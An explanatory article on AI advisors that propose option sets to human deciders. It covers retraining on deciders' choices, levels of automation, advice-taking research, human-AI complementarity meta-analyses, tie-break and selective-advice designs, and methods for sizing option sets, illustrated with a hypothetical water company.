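# AI advisors and human deciders: choosing among AI-proposed options and retraining on the choices

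## How the arrangement works and where it came from

An AI advisor is an AI system that proposes what to do in a case. A person, the decider, makes the final choice and answers for it. Some organisations also record what the decider chose and how good the decider thought it was, and use the record to revise the AI system. The decider then handles the case at hand and also provides the data that shapes the system's later proposals.

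The arrangement has no settled name. MIT Sloan's *What is intelligent choice architecture?* draws on work by researchers David Kiron and Michael Schrage to describe a similar arrangement, in which AI systems create and present choices for human decision makers and learn from outcomes to improve later sets of choices. The ideas behind it are much older. In 1978, engineers were already ranking ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, and psychologists have studied advisors and deciders in the laboratory since at least the 1990s.

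### The five steps

1. A case arrives.
2. The AI advisor proposes an option set, meaning the options that the decider will see for this case.
3. The decider chooses one option and gives a rating, a score for the option's quality that the system records separately from the choice.
4. The outcome follows. This is what happened after the choice, measured independently of what the decider or the AI advisor thought.
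5. At intervals, the developers retrain the model on the records of many cases.

The first four steps resemble a cycle that *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls AI-advised human decision making. An input arrives, the AI suggests an action, the person decides, and the environment returns a payoff. The payoff depends on the action taken, the best action (which nobody sees) and costs such as time spent. The cycle differs from the arrangement here in that the AI suggests only one action and the person gives no rating.

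A hypothetical water company uses an AI advisor that gives the dispatcher on duty up to four repair plans for each reported fault. When a resident reports weak pressure on a street, the advisor proposes three: replace a suspect valve, clamp a weak joint and come back next week, or send an inspector first. The dispatcher picks the clamp and rates it 4 out of 5. Two weeks later, pressure sensors show whether the repair worked. Every month, the company retrains the model on the previous month's faults.

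It is useful to record the choice, the rating and the outcome because they can conflict. A dispatcher may pick a plan but rate it 2 because the other plans were worse, and a plan rated 5 may fail. The outcome is known only for the plan the crew carried out, so nobody finds out how the new valve would have performed.

### Models, labels and rewards

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. Supervised learning uses a set of input–output pairs, usually a very large one, that describes earlier decisions, as Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford explain in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions* (2018). The output in each pair is the training label, the answer that training pushes the model towards for that input. At the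 invented water company, the input is the fault report, and the label could be the plan that the dispatcher picked. Retraining means running the process again with newer records. It produces a new version of the model with different weights, which is not guaranteed to do better on every kind of case.

Labels suit cases where someone can say what the right output was. Developers can also use a reward, a number they assign to an output the model has already produced. Training then adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-suggestion model on live use, describes a very simple reward. The software records an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab to take a suggestion, and a rejection if the programmer makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. It therefore records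 a rejection even when the programmer has only stepped away, so the reward is partly based on a guess about what the programmer thought.

The dispatcher's rating of 4 out of 5 could also serve as a reward, as could the sensor reading two weeks later. Preece and colleagues' diagram of a decision loop feeds back only data on the results of the action. Choices and ratings are a different kind of evidence because they record someone's opinion before the results are in. What the model gets better at depends on which of these records the developers train it on.

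### The fast loop and the slow loop

Steps 1 to 4 make up the fast loop, which covers one decision and its outcome. The slow loop is one retraining on everything the fast loop has produced since the previous retraining.

While the fast loop runs, the model stays fixed and the person learns. Bansal and colleagues describe the person as building a mental model of the AI's reliability, which in its simplest form is a function that labels each input "trust" or "do not trust". The invented dispatchers might notice, after a few dozen faults, that the plans are sound for burst mains but not for one old district. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) treats this as a learning problem in which a person makes every decision and works out through repeated interactions how best to use the AI. The person has to see outcomes to learn which plans work, because a dispatcher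 who never hears back from the crews can learn only which plans look good.

In the slow loop the model changes, and at first the person learns nothing. This loop takes a month at the invented water company, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes a cycle of about five hours for its Composer model, from collecting user interactions to releasing the update. After a release, some of what the decider knew about the old version no longer applies. Bansal and colleagues found in experiments that, for this reason, an update that makes the model more accurate can worsen the joint result of the person and the model.

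The loops also affect each other. When a dispatcher falls into over-reliance, which means following the AI advisor when it is wrong, the model's errors enter the next retraining as human choices.

### Levels of automation

The engineering ancestor of the arrangement comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They did not believe that anyone could yet build a fully autonomous machine for such work, and they looked for ways to get some of the benefits of automation without one. Many people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank proposed their scale to counter that view, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan's later account. Most authors now reproduce it in a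 condensed form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
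| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

A decider with an option set works at level 2 or level 3, and the invented dispatcher, who sees at most four plans, is at level 3. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested a present-day version of level 3 with 1,600 participants in a wildfire-containment game. An AI agent narrowed the set of possible actions, and the player picked from what remained. These players did about 30% better than players without the agent's help, and more than 2% better than the agent playing alone. The agent alone far outplayed unaided people, and adding human choice improved its results slightly.

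Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, dispute the idea, implied by the numbering, that power passes steadily from the person to the computer as the level rises. When the computer fetches options and a person selects one, it is unclear who holds the power if the computer can also filter the options and the person has no other way of knowing what exists. At the water company, for example, dispatchers may stop thinking of a kind of repair that the AI advisor never lists, even if they remain free to order it.

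Johnson and colleagues also note that the title of the original table limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers extended it to whole systems and teams. As Sheridan and Verplank wrote it, the scale covers the fast loop but not retraining. Critics have complained that it gives designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies that the 1978 work was never meant to.

### The judge-advisor system

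Psychologists arrived at the same division of labour independently. In a judge-advisor system, the judge has sole authority over the decision, and one or more advisors only supply input. Researchers usually trace the design to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995).

In the typical experiment, as Bailey, Leon and colleagues describe it in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022), the judge first estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees the advisor's estimate and may revise. Researchers compute the weight of advice from the three numbers:

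weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A judge who first estimates 400 km, is advised 500 km and settles on 430 km has a weight of advice of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1.

Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested the advice would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Moving about halfway would usually be sensible, because the average of independent, well-meant estimates tends to be more accurate than a single one. So people mostly took too little advice, and the advisor's description was the only factor that independently predicted how much they took. A company that introduces its AI advisor to staff as an expert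 is probably changing how often they follow it, regardless of its accuracy. However, these participants were adjusting numbers, so the findings may not apply to choices such as picking a repair plan.

*Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review that drew on 120 articles, extended this research to AI advisors. The experimental design is now common in work on people and AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, predicted one of two outcomes and stated their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again.

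The first prediction in that sequence is a blind choice, made before, or without, seeing what the AI advisor proposes. It gives researchers a baseline for measuring the advice's influence. The invented dispatchers see the plans straight away, so their employer cannot tell from its records whether the AI advisor persuaded a dispatcher or the dispatcher would have ordered the same repair anyway. The laboratory design also has a gap, because it ends with the judge's revised answer and uses none of the results to improve the advisor.

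### Arrangements that resemble it

Approving a single recommendation, at levels 4 and 5, is similar to choosing from a set of options but provides less information for training. Approval shows that the decider found the proposal acceptable, while a choice also shows which alternatives the decider passed over.

In automation with a veto, at level 6, the computer acts unless someone stops it. Preece and colleagues place this at the opposite extreme from advice, and *Advice from artificial intelligence* leaves such systems out of its review. These systems also produce poor training records, because a person who doesn't veto an action may have agreed with it or may not have been paying attention. In other systems, the model handles the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a human. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* treats that as a fundamentally different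 problem from one where a human makes every decision.

In paid labelling, a developer pays people to compare or score a model's outputs and trains the model on their answers, much like the learning in step 5. But no street repair or other action follows from a labeller's preference, so there is no outcome to check it against and nobody has to answer for a bad result.

### Three forms in practice

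Of the forms in real use, code suggestion has the most active retraining loop. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. GitHub has also shipped several major updates to the model behind its next-edit suggestions. A programmer using Tab accepts or rejects a suggestion rather than choosing among several, so this form is close to approving a single recommendation.

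Clinical decision support software gives doctors recommendations about a patient's care. In the United States, some of this software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets certain criteria. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted one of these as requiring a list of options, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Critics said this forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best path, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Under its revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA will not object to a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the tool meets the other criteria. The dispute was about what the doctor sees, and a tool can satisfy such a rule even if its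 developer never retrains it on doctors' choices.

A planning tool for manufacturing comes closest to keeping the full record. In *Towards Active Learning Based Smart Assistant for Manufacturing*, Zajec, Rožanec and colleagues (2021) built software that forecasts customer demand for a European car-industry manufacturer and then suggests ways to ship the goods, such as booking a new transport or using an existing one with spare room. For each decision, the software stores the options shown, links them to the one the planner selected, and prompts the planner for reasons. Anyone who later trains on the choices can therefore see which options the planner rejected. However, the software used simple rules of thumb to generate the options, and Zajec and colleagues had not put it into production. They left learning from the planners' choices to future work.

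## Deciding whether a person choosing from AI proposals is the right arrangement

Letting a person choose from an AI advisor's proposals is only one way to share out a decision, and often not the most accurate one. An organisation that is about to set it up has at least five arrangements to pick from:

- A person decides alone.
- The AI decides alone.
- The AI advises and a person decides.
- A person and the AI judge the case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.
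- A person decides, and the AI advises only in cases where its advice is likely to help.

Whether a person should choose from AI proposals depends largely on how accurate the person and the AI are separately, and on whether they make mistakes on the same cases. It also depends on how well the person can tell good advice from bad, which most people find hard.

### How pairs compare with people and with AI

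The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. An effect size is the difference between two groups in a unit that makes different experiments comparable. The unit here is Hedges' g:

g = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

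The standard deviation measures how spread out individual scores are, and g also includes a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those, the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This comparison is strict because the better performer is identified from the results, whereas an organisation has to choose beforehand. Still, complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, can't be assumed. A company that compares assisted staff only with unassisted staff will probably see an improvement, but won't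 learn whether the AI would have done better alone.

An earlier meta-analysis found the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with older, non-generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended most on which was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

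One experiment in that collection produced both results with the same interface. In classifying bird images, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI again 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the numbers, and if it is right, human review is a less reliable safeguard on tasks where people are weak.

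Dividing the labour may work better than having the person and the AI both make the whole decision. As of 2024, only three experiments had assigned them separate sub-tasks in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 data, pairs that divided the work did better, measured both against people alone (p = 0.005) and against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something for future experiments to test. They made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

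They also list limitations of the main results. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that unfavourable results went unpublished. Few experiments tested the AI alone, and those may be unusual; removing outliers shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. The results don't cover long-term effects such as loss of skill. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

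The biggest limit of these results for someone setting up a particular system is how much they vary. Over 90% of the spread came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. Looking at a single field doesn't yet help much. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies. Two could be pooled on diagnostic accuracy, and the combined estimate was compatible with anything from severe harm to enormous benefit. An organisation will learn more by testing its own staff, the AI, and the two together on the same few hundred past cases.

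### What a person can add

When a question has a right answer, a person can improve on the AI only if the AI is wrong and the person is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often that happens. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions and the majority of people on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9%, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have raised accuracy by no more than 8.9 percentage points. The best rule they tried, which compared how confident each side was, raised it by 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did little to show when the people's answer was the better choice.

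Xu and colleagues also tested something close to an option set. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people saw its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly from questions the AI had got right, and the gain on those it got wrong was too small to distinguish from chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. The participants were members of the public answering unfamiliar questions, so an experienced dispatcher may do better. But a stronger model would probably make fewer errors for people to catch.

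A theoretical model helps to explain when advice backfires. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the benefit of advice into two parts:

benefit of advice = value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge − cost of the person's mistakes in using it

They study the mistake of double counting evidence. Suppose the invented water company's AI advisor recommends a new valve because of a pressure reading the dispatcher has already seen. The dispatcher may treat the recommendation as additional evidence and become too sure.

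The result then depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With low overlap, advice helps even a person who double counts. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person less accurate, while advice from a better one helps. With high overlap, advising is never the best arrangement in the model, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In all three cases, the AI alone is eventually the most accurate if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. These results are about accuracy in a simplified model, but they are a reason to ask, before building anything, what the decider knows that the AI doesn't.

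### Independent judgements with a tie-break

One way to keep people from reacting badly to an AI's advice is not to show it to them. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tie-break method with ordinary AI advice on ten published datasets, which together held over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The tie-break method was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

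The difference arose in the cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people with advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They were good at resisting bad advice but showed under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI advisor when it is right. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, under-reliance did more harm than accepting wrong advice. A second person who had not seen the AI's answer sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

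A worked example shows how these rates add up. Suppose that at the invented water company each fault has one of two causes. A dispatcher identifies the right one 70% of the time (p = 0.70), the AI does so 77% of the time (a = 0.77), and their errors are independent. Following Berger and colleagues, the accuracy of each method is the sum of three parts:

| | Both right at first | Only the dispatcher right at first | Only the AI right at first | Total |
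|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-break | p × a = 53.9% | p × (1 − a) × p = 11.3% | (1 − p) × a × p = 16.2% | 81.3% |
| Advice | p × a = 53.9% | p × (1 − a) × 0.80 = 12.9% | (1 − p) × a × 0.34 = 7.9% | 74.6% |

The advised dispatcher, at about 75%, does better than the unaided one but worse than the AI alone. The dispatcher would have to accept correct opposing advice 44% of the time, instead of 34%, to match the AI, and 63% of the time to match the tie-break.

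The tie-break needs a second dispatcher for 39% of faults. If every human judgement costs the same, moving from advice to the tie-break is worthwhile once a wrong diagnosis costs more than about six judgements. Moving from the AI alone to the tie-break adds much more human work for a smaller gain, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis costs more than about 32 judgements.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that the dispatcher is no more or less likely to fail on a case when the AI fails on it. In practice, some faults are hard for everyone. Berger and colleagues report averages that allow a rough calculation of the effect. In their data, the person and the AI were both right in about 56% of cases, only the AI in 21% and only the person in 13%, so the person was 69% accurate and the AI 77%, almost the same as in the example. But with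 the tie-breakers' actual success rates of 71% and 47%, the tie-break method reaches about 77%, level with the AI alone, and advice reaches about 74%. Dependence between errors roughly halves the tie-break's lead over advice and eliminates its lead over the AI.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, found the same thing more directly. It compared the method with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. The method was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. The study's calculations show that the method is most likely to beat both when the AI and the people are about equally accurate and their errors do not coincide too often. The method is therefore a good replacement for a panel of people and a way to keep people involved with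 a smaller loss of accuracy, but it does not reliably outperform a strong AI.

The tie-break method also fails if people are close to guessing. On one set of hotel reviews, where people were 51% accurate, it did worse than some forms of AI advice that came with explanations. The choice of tie-breaker matters too. Pairing a weak performer with a strong tie-breaker scored 17 points higher than giving the weak performer AI advice, while using a weak tie-breaker did slightly worse than advice, so it makes sense to save the most experienced dispatchers for the disagreements.

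Nobody has yet shown that this works as well in a live workplace. The researchers combined existing answers from people who didn't know they were breaking a tie, whereas a real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed. The cases also had only two possible answers. With four repair plans, two dispatchers and the AI could each pick a different one.

Separate judgment has a more basic mismatch with planning, because the dispatcher has to come up with a plan without help and the company loses plans the dispatcher would not have thought of. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with the better of the two working alone, and found that the pairs' relative performance was significantly better when creating content than when choosing from fixed answers. So the invented company might use the tie-break to diagnose a fault and an option set to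 plan the repair.

### Advising only when it is likely to help

An AI advisor can also give advice only in some cases. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a model to decide when to show people an algorithm's estimate. They used 6,250 earlier human predictions and labelled each one "advise" if the algorithm had come closer to the truth than the person. They then randomly assigned 1,096 online participants to five groups and asked them to predict how likely criminal defendants were to break their release terms. In one group, each participant first made a prediction without seeing the algorithm's estimate, and the model then decided whether to show it. Other groups got the estimate every time, never, or at random.

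The model gave its group advice in 37% of cases. That group scored 0.622 (1 is perfect), against 0.578 with constant advice and 0.560 with none. Advice at random moments did no better than constant advice, so the timing mattered. The selectively advised group also did slightly better than the algorithm alone on this scale, but worse on one that gives large errors more weight. It raised fewer false alarms than the group with constant advice (23% against 38%) but missed more violations (51% against 42%), so whether its mix of mistakes is an improvement depends on which kind does more harm.

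Participants were also more likely to adopt selective advice exactly when it differed from their own estimate, doing so in 73.5% of cases, compared with 30.5% for constant advice. Another drawback of constant advice was that it discouraged estimates of zero risk. The algorithm never gave that answer, and participants who always saw its estimates almost never did either. Unaided participants gave it 10.5% of the time and were unusually accurate when they did, so people who copied the algorithm were losing one of the things they did better.

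*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information in a case as the expected error without the information minus the expected error with it. The best rule for when to advise is to show the information only if that value is positive. If there is a limit on how often the system can do so, it should start with the cases where the value is highest.

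Estimating the value is harder because nobody can watch the same person decide the same case both with and without advice. The hypothetical water company would need to withhold the plans for a random share of faults and compare the results. In two user studies, the learned rule did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the information. The advantage varied by task, possibly because people follow information less when they haven't asked for it.

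People react differently to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 people making personal finance decisions. For some, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone then got advice on two more. People who rated their own financial skill highly accepted this later advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always advised. For the rest, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice was always sound and was withheld at random, so these figures reflect reactions to the withholding itself. Selective advice therefore looks more promising for experienced dispatchers than for trainees, who may need help most when the system withholds it.

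### Dividing the work

If advising is the right arrangement, the organisation still has to decide who does which part. The table gives a starting point, with examples from the invented water company.

| Task | Who leads | What the other side contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the objectives | People, before any case arrives | The AI suggests objectives they may have missed | Managers decide how repair costs count against hours without water |
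| Generate options | The AI advisor | The decider says when a useful option is missing | The advisor lists up to four repair plans |
| Supply facts the AI cannot see | The decider | The AI shows which facts it used | The dispatcher knows that the crew's digger has broken down |
| Weigh values | The decider, within the objectives | The AI sets out what each option gives up | The dispatcher chooses between a closed road tonight and low pressure all week |
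| Sign | The decider | The system records what it showed | The dispatcher's name goes on the work order |

People should set the objectives because an AI can thoroughly answer the wrong question. Xu and colleagues had their model break questions into sub-tasks for people to check, which helped on some sets of questions but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might have been acting deceptively, the model produced sub-tasks about gardening, so nobody got to judge whether the AI was being deceptive.

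AI systems are still useful for suggesting objectives. Hunter, in *Human Expertise Improves AI Decision Quality*, reports on a study that compared lists of objectives from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and other models with lists by professional decision analysts. The models' individual suggestions were often reasonable, but the lists as a whole had gaps and repetitions and mixed up goals with ways of reaching them. Better prompting noticeably improved the lists. Newer models may do better still, but a complete list would not settle which objectives the company ought to care about.

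But managers can't settle everything in advance. Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues (2025) write in *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* that people often discover what they want only by comparing real options. Their software shows people concrete options that challenge their stated criteria, then lets them revise the criteria. In a pilot with 11 people, some who had seen their decision as a choice between two options found intermediate ones. This supports letting the AI generate the options, and suggests managers should revisit the objectives after the first few months of dispatchers' choices. How far the decider may go outside the AI's proposals is a separate design decision.

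### Keeping a decider when the AI is more accurate

On accuracy alone, the evidence often favours letting a strong AI decide. There are three main arguments for keeping a person anyway.

The first reason to keep a person involved is accountability. Unlike an AI system, a person can explain a decision, answer for it and face consequences. Berger and colleagues give this as a reason to keep people involved in serious decisions, and some laws require human oversight.

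Another argument for a human decider is that they may know facts that never reached the records, such as a broken digger or a caller who sounded confused. The AI's accuracy on past records doesn't cover these facts, so a decider who has them can be right to overrule an AI that is better on average. This works only if the decider keeps looking for such facts. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models people who can gather more facts, at a cost, after they have seen AI advice. It shows that the advice can make the final decision better or worse, because it changes what they go on to find out. For example, a dispatcher who would have phoned the crew may not bother once a sensible plan is on the screen.

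The argument from contested values is different because it is about what "more accurate" means. Most of the tasks in the experiments above had right answers, such as whether a lesion was cancerous. But there is no right answer to how many hours of low pressure justify closing a road, and a model trained on past choices can only repeat how people settled that question before. People also seem to care who acts. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants were more likely to refuse AI altogether when it would act for them than when it would only advise on the same task.

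All three arguments assume that the person really decides. Someone who approves a plan every 20 seconds, sees only what the AI saw and needs a manager's permission to refuse adds no private information and weighs no values. They also provide little accountability, because they take the blame for errors they had no real chance to prevent, while the people who chose the system and set the pace do not. Berger and colleagues describe a related paradox in which AI advice leaves people the final say but can weaken their ability to use it well.

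This reply seems right, but it counts only against nominal deciders. The invented company could find out whether its dispatchers are nominal deciders by asking them to note any fact the AI advisor lacked, and checking whether repairs go better when they overrule its preferred plan for that reason. If dispatchers almost never have such a fact, and the plans for a type of fault differ only in how likely they are to work, having dispatchers approve each repair adds very little. The company would do better to automate those repairs under a named manager who answers for the results, and give the dispatchers more time for faults where they know something the AI doesn't or where the plans involve a real conflict of values.

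## Building the set of options

A decision made from an option set can go wrong in two ways. The set may contain no good option, or it may contain one that the decider passes over. If the decider has to stay within the set, then:

chance of a good decision = c × h

Here c is the chance that the set contains a good option, and h is the chance that the decider picks a good option when there is one. Adding options raises c but usually lowers h, because the decider has more to compare and more ways to be misled.

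### How many options

Suppose the invented water company tested its dispatchers on past faults and got these figures:

| Plans shown | c | h | c × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 93% | 82% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 95% | 86% | 82% |

If the AI advisor proposes only one plan and the human can't refuse it, the advisor is deciding alone. A fourth plan rarely adds a good option that the first three lacked, and the wrong picks it causes outweigh that benefit.

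At least one large experiment found the fall in h. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories after a classifier, a model that assigns cases to categories, had narrowed the list. When the right category was still on the list, people found it more often in shorter lists, except on the easiest photographs.

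The best number of options also changes from case to case. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared lists of a fixed length with lists that grew when the model was less certain. The 450 participants each did one of three tasks, such as naming objects in photographs, with a fixed list, a variable list or no list. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, yet people were more accurate with the variable ones on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The variable lists were shorter on average, and people could tell from their length how hard the case was. They did not always save time, because people had to read them. In an emotion-recognition task, people without a list were the fastest.

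The invented company should therefore show at most four plans. If it always shows four, easy cases will include plans that nobody should pick.

### How good the worst option may be

If the number of options can vary, the list needs some other cutoff. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* uses quality, listing each action that the AI scores nearly as high as the best one. The method has five steps.

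1. The AI scores every action available in the current situation.
2. The software rescales the scores so that the best becomes 1 and the worst becomes 0: rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
3. It adds a little noise, meaning a small random amount that is the same for every action except the best, which gets none.
4. It keeps the best action and every other action whose score is now within a margin, ε (epsilon), of the best.
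5. The designers tune ε by trying different values on real users.

Suppose the hypothetical company's AI advisor scores four plans for a street with weak pressure. Ignoring the noise, the rule works like this:

| Plan | Score | Rescaled score | Distance from best | Kept at ε = 0.1 | Kept at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the valve | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Clamp the joint | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.09 | Yes | Yes |
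| Send an inspector | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | No | Yes |
| Flush the pipe | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | No | No |

The AI and the dispatcher share the decision when the margin is between 0 and 1. At 0, only the valve is kept, so the AI makes the decision, and at 1 all four plans are kept, so the dispatcher chooses without the AI's help.

Rescaling the scores separately for each case, as the software does in this example, hides how close the plans are to each other and how good they are. Scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87 become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so a margin of 0.1 keeps only one plan although all four are almost equally good. Scores of 0.20, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01 leave two plans on the list although neither is any good. If the raw scores have a fixed meaning, such as the estimated chance that a repair lasts a year, the company would do better to apply the margin to the raw scores and also set a minimum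 score.

### Tuning the margin

The best margin depends on what people do with the lists, so nobody can work it out from the AI's scores alone. The researchers treat the search for it as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of plays to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each value of ε is a machine, one play is a whole game by a person using that margin, and the payout is the person's score.

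There are infinitely many values between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can't try them all. The noise helps with this. Without it, a tiny increase in ε could suddenly let a new action onto the list and change the results abruptly. With it, the average score changes gradually, so a result at one margin is also evidence about nearby ones. The algorithm can then zoom in:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and test the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75, with several plays.
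2. Discard any part of the range whose average score is far below the best.
3. Cut the remaining parts in half, and test each new midpoint with more plays than before.
4. Repeat until the plays run out, then use the best midpoint.

Each participant played the wildfire game ten times on a map of 100 tiles. On each turn they chose one burning tile to put out, and the software blocked the tiles outside the action set. Margins of about 0.08 to 0.12 worked best and produced the gains of about 30% over unaided players and just over 2% over the AI alone. The score is a penalty for every tile that catches fire, so the gain over unaided players means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost. The AI had the same map as the players, so the improvement over the AI did not depend on players having extra information.

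In theory, the best margin can't do worse on average than the person or the AI alone, because both are settings of ε, but someone has to find that margin. The researchers collected games at preset margins and afterwards tested the algorithm on the results, in one run with 30,000 simulated plays. A company with 300 faults a month would need more than eight years to collect that many cases. Assigning three or four margins to faults at random and comparing the repairs would be more realistic. The evidence for the method also comes from only one toy game so far, with a single margin for every situation. A real dispatcher may need a wider margin for unfamiliar faults than for routine ones.

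### Sets with a coverage guarantee

An earlier method, conformal prediction, suits classification, where each case has one right answer from a fixed list. It produces a set that contains the right answer with a chance the designer picks in advance:

probability that the set contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α

The designer chooses the error rate α. An α of 0.1 gives 90% coverage.

Say the invented company wants a list of likely causes for each fault. It takes 99 past faults that the model did not train on and whose true cause is known. For each, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause, so a high number means the model was badly wrong. It sorts the 99 numbers from low to high and takes the 90th, which is 0.85. From then on, it lists every cause that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 60% to a faulty valve, 25% to a leaking joint,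 10% to a blockage and 5% to a valve left closed, the company lists only the first two.

The guarantee assumes that the new fault is the same kind of case as the 99 old ones. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the true cause is on the list.

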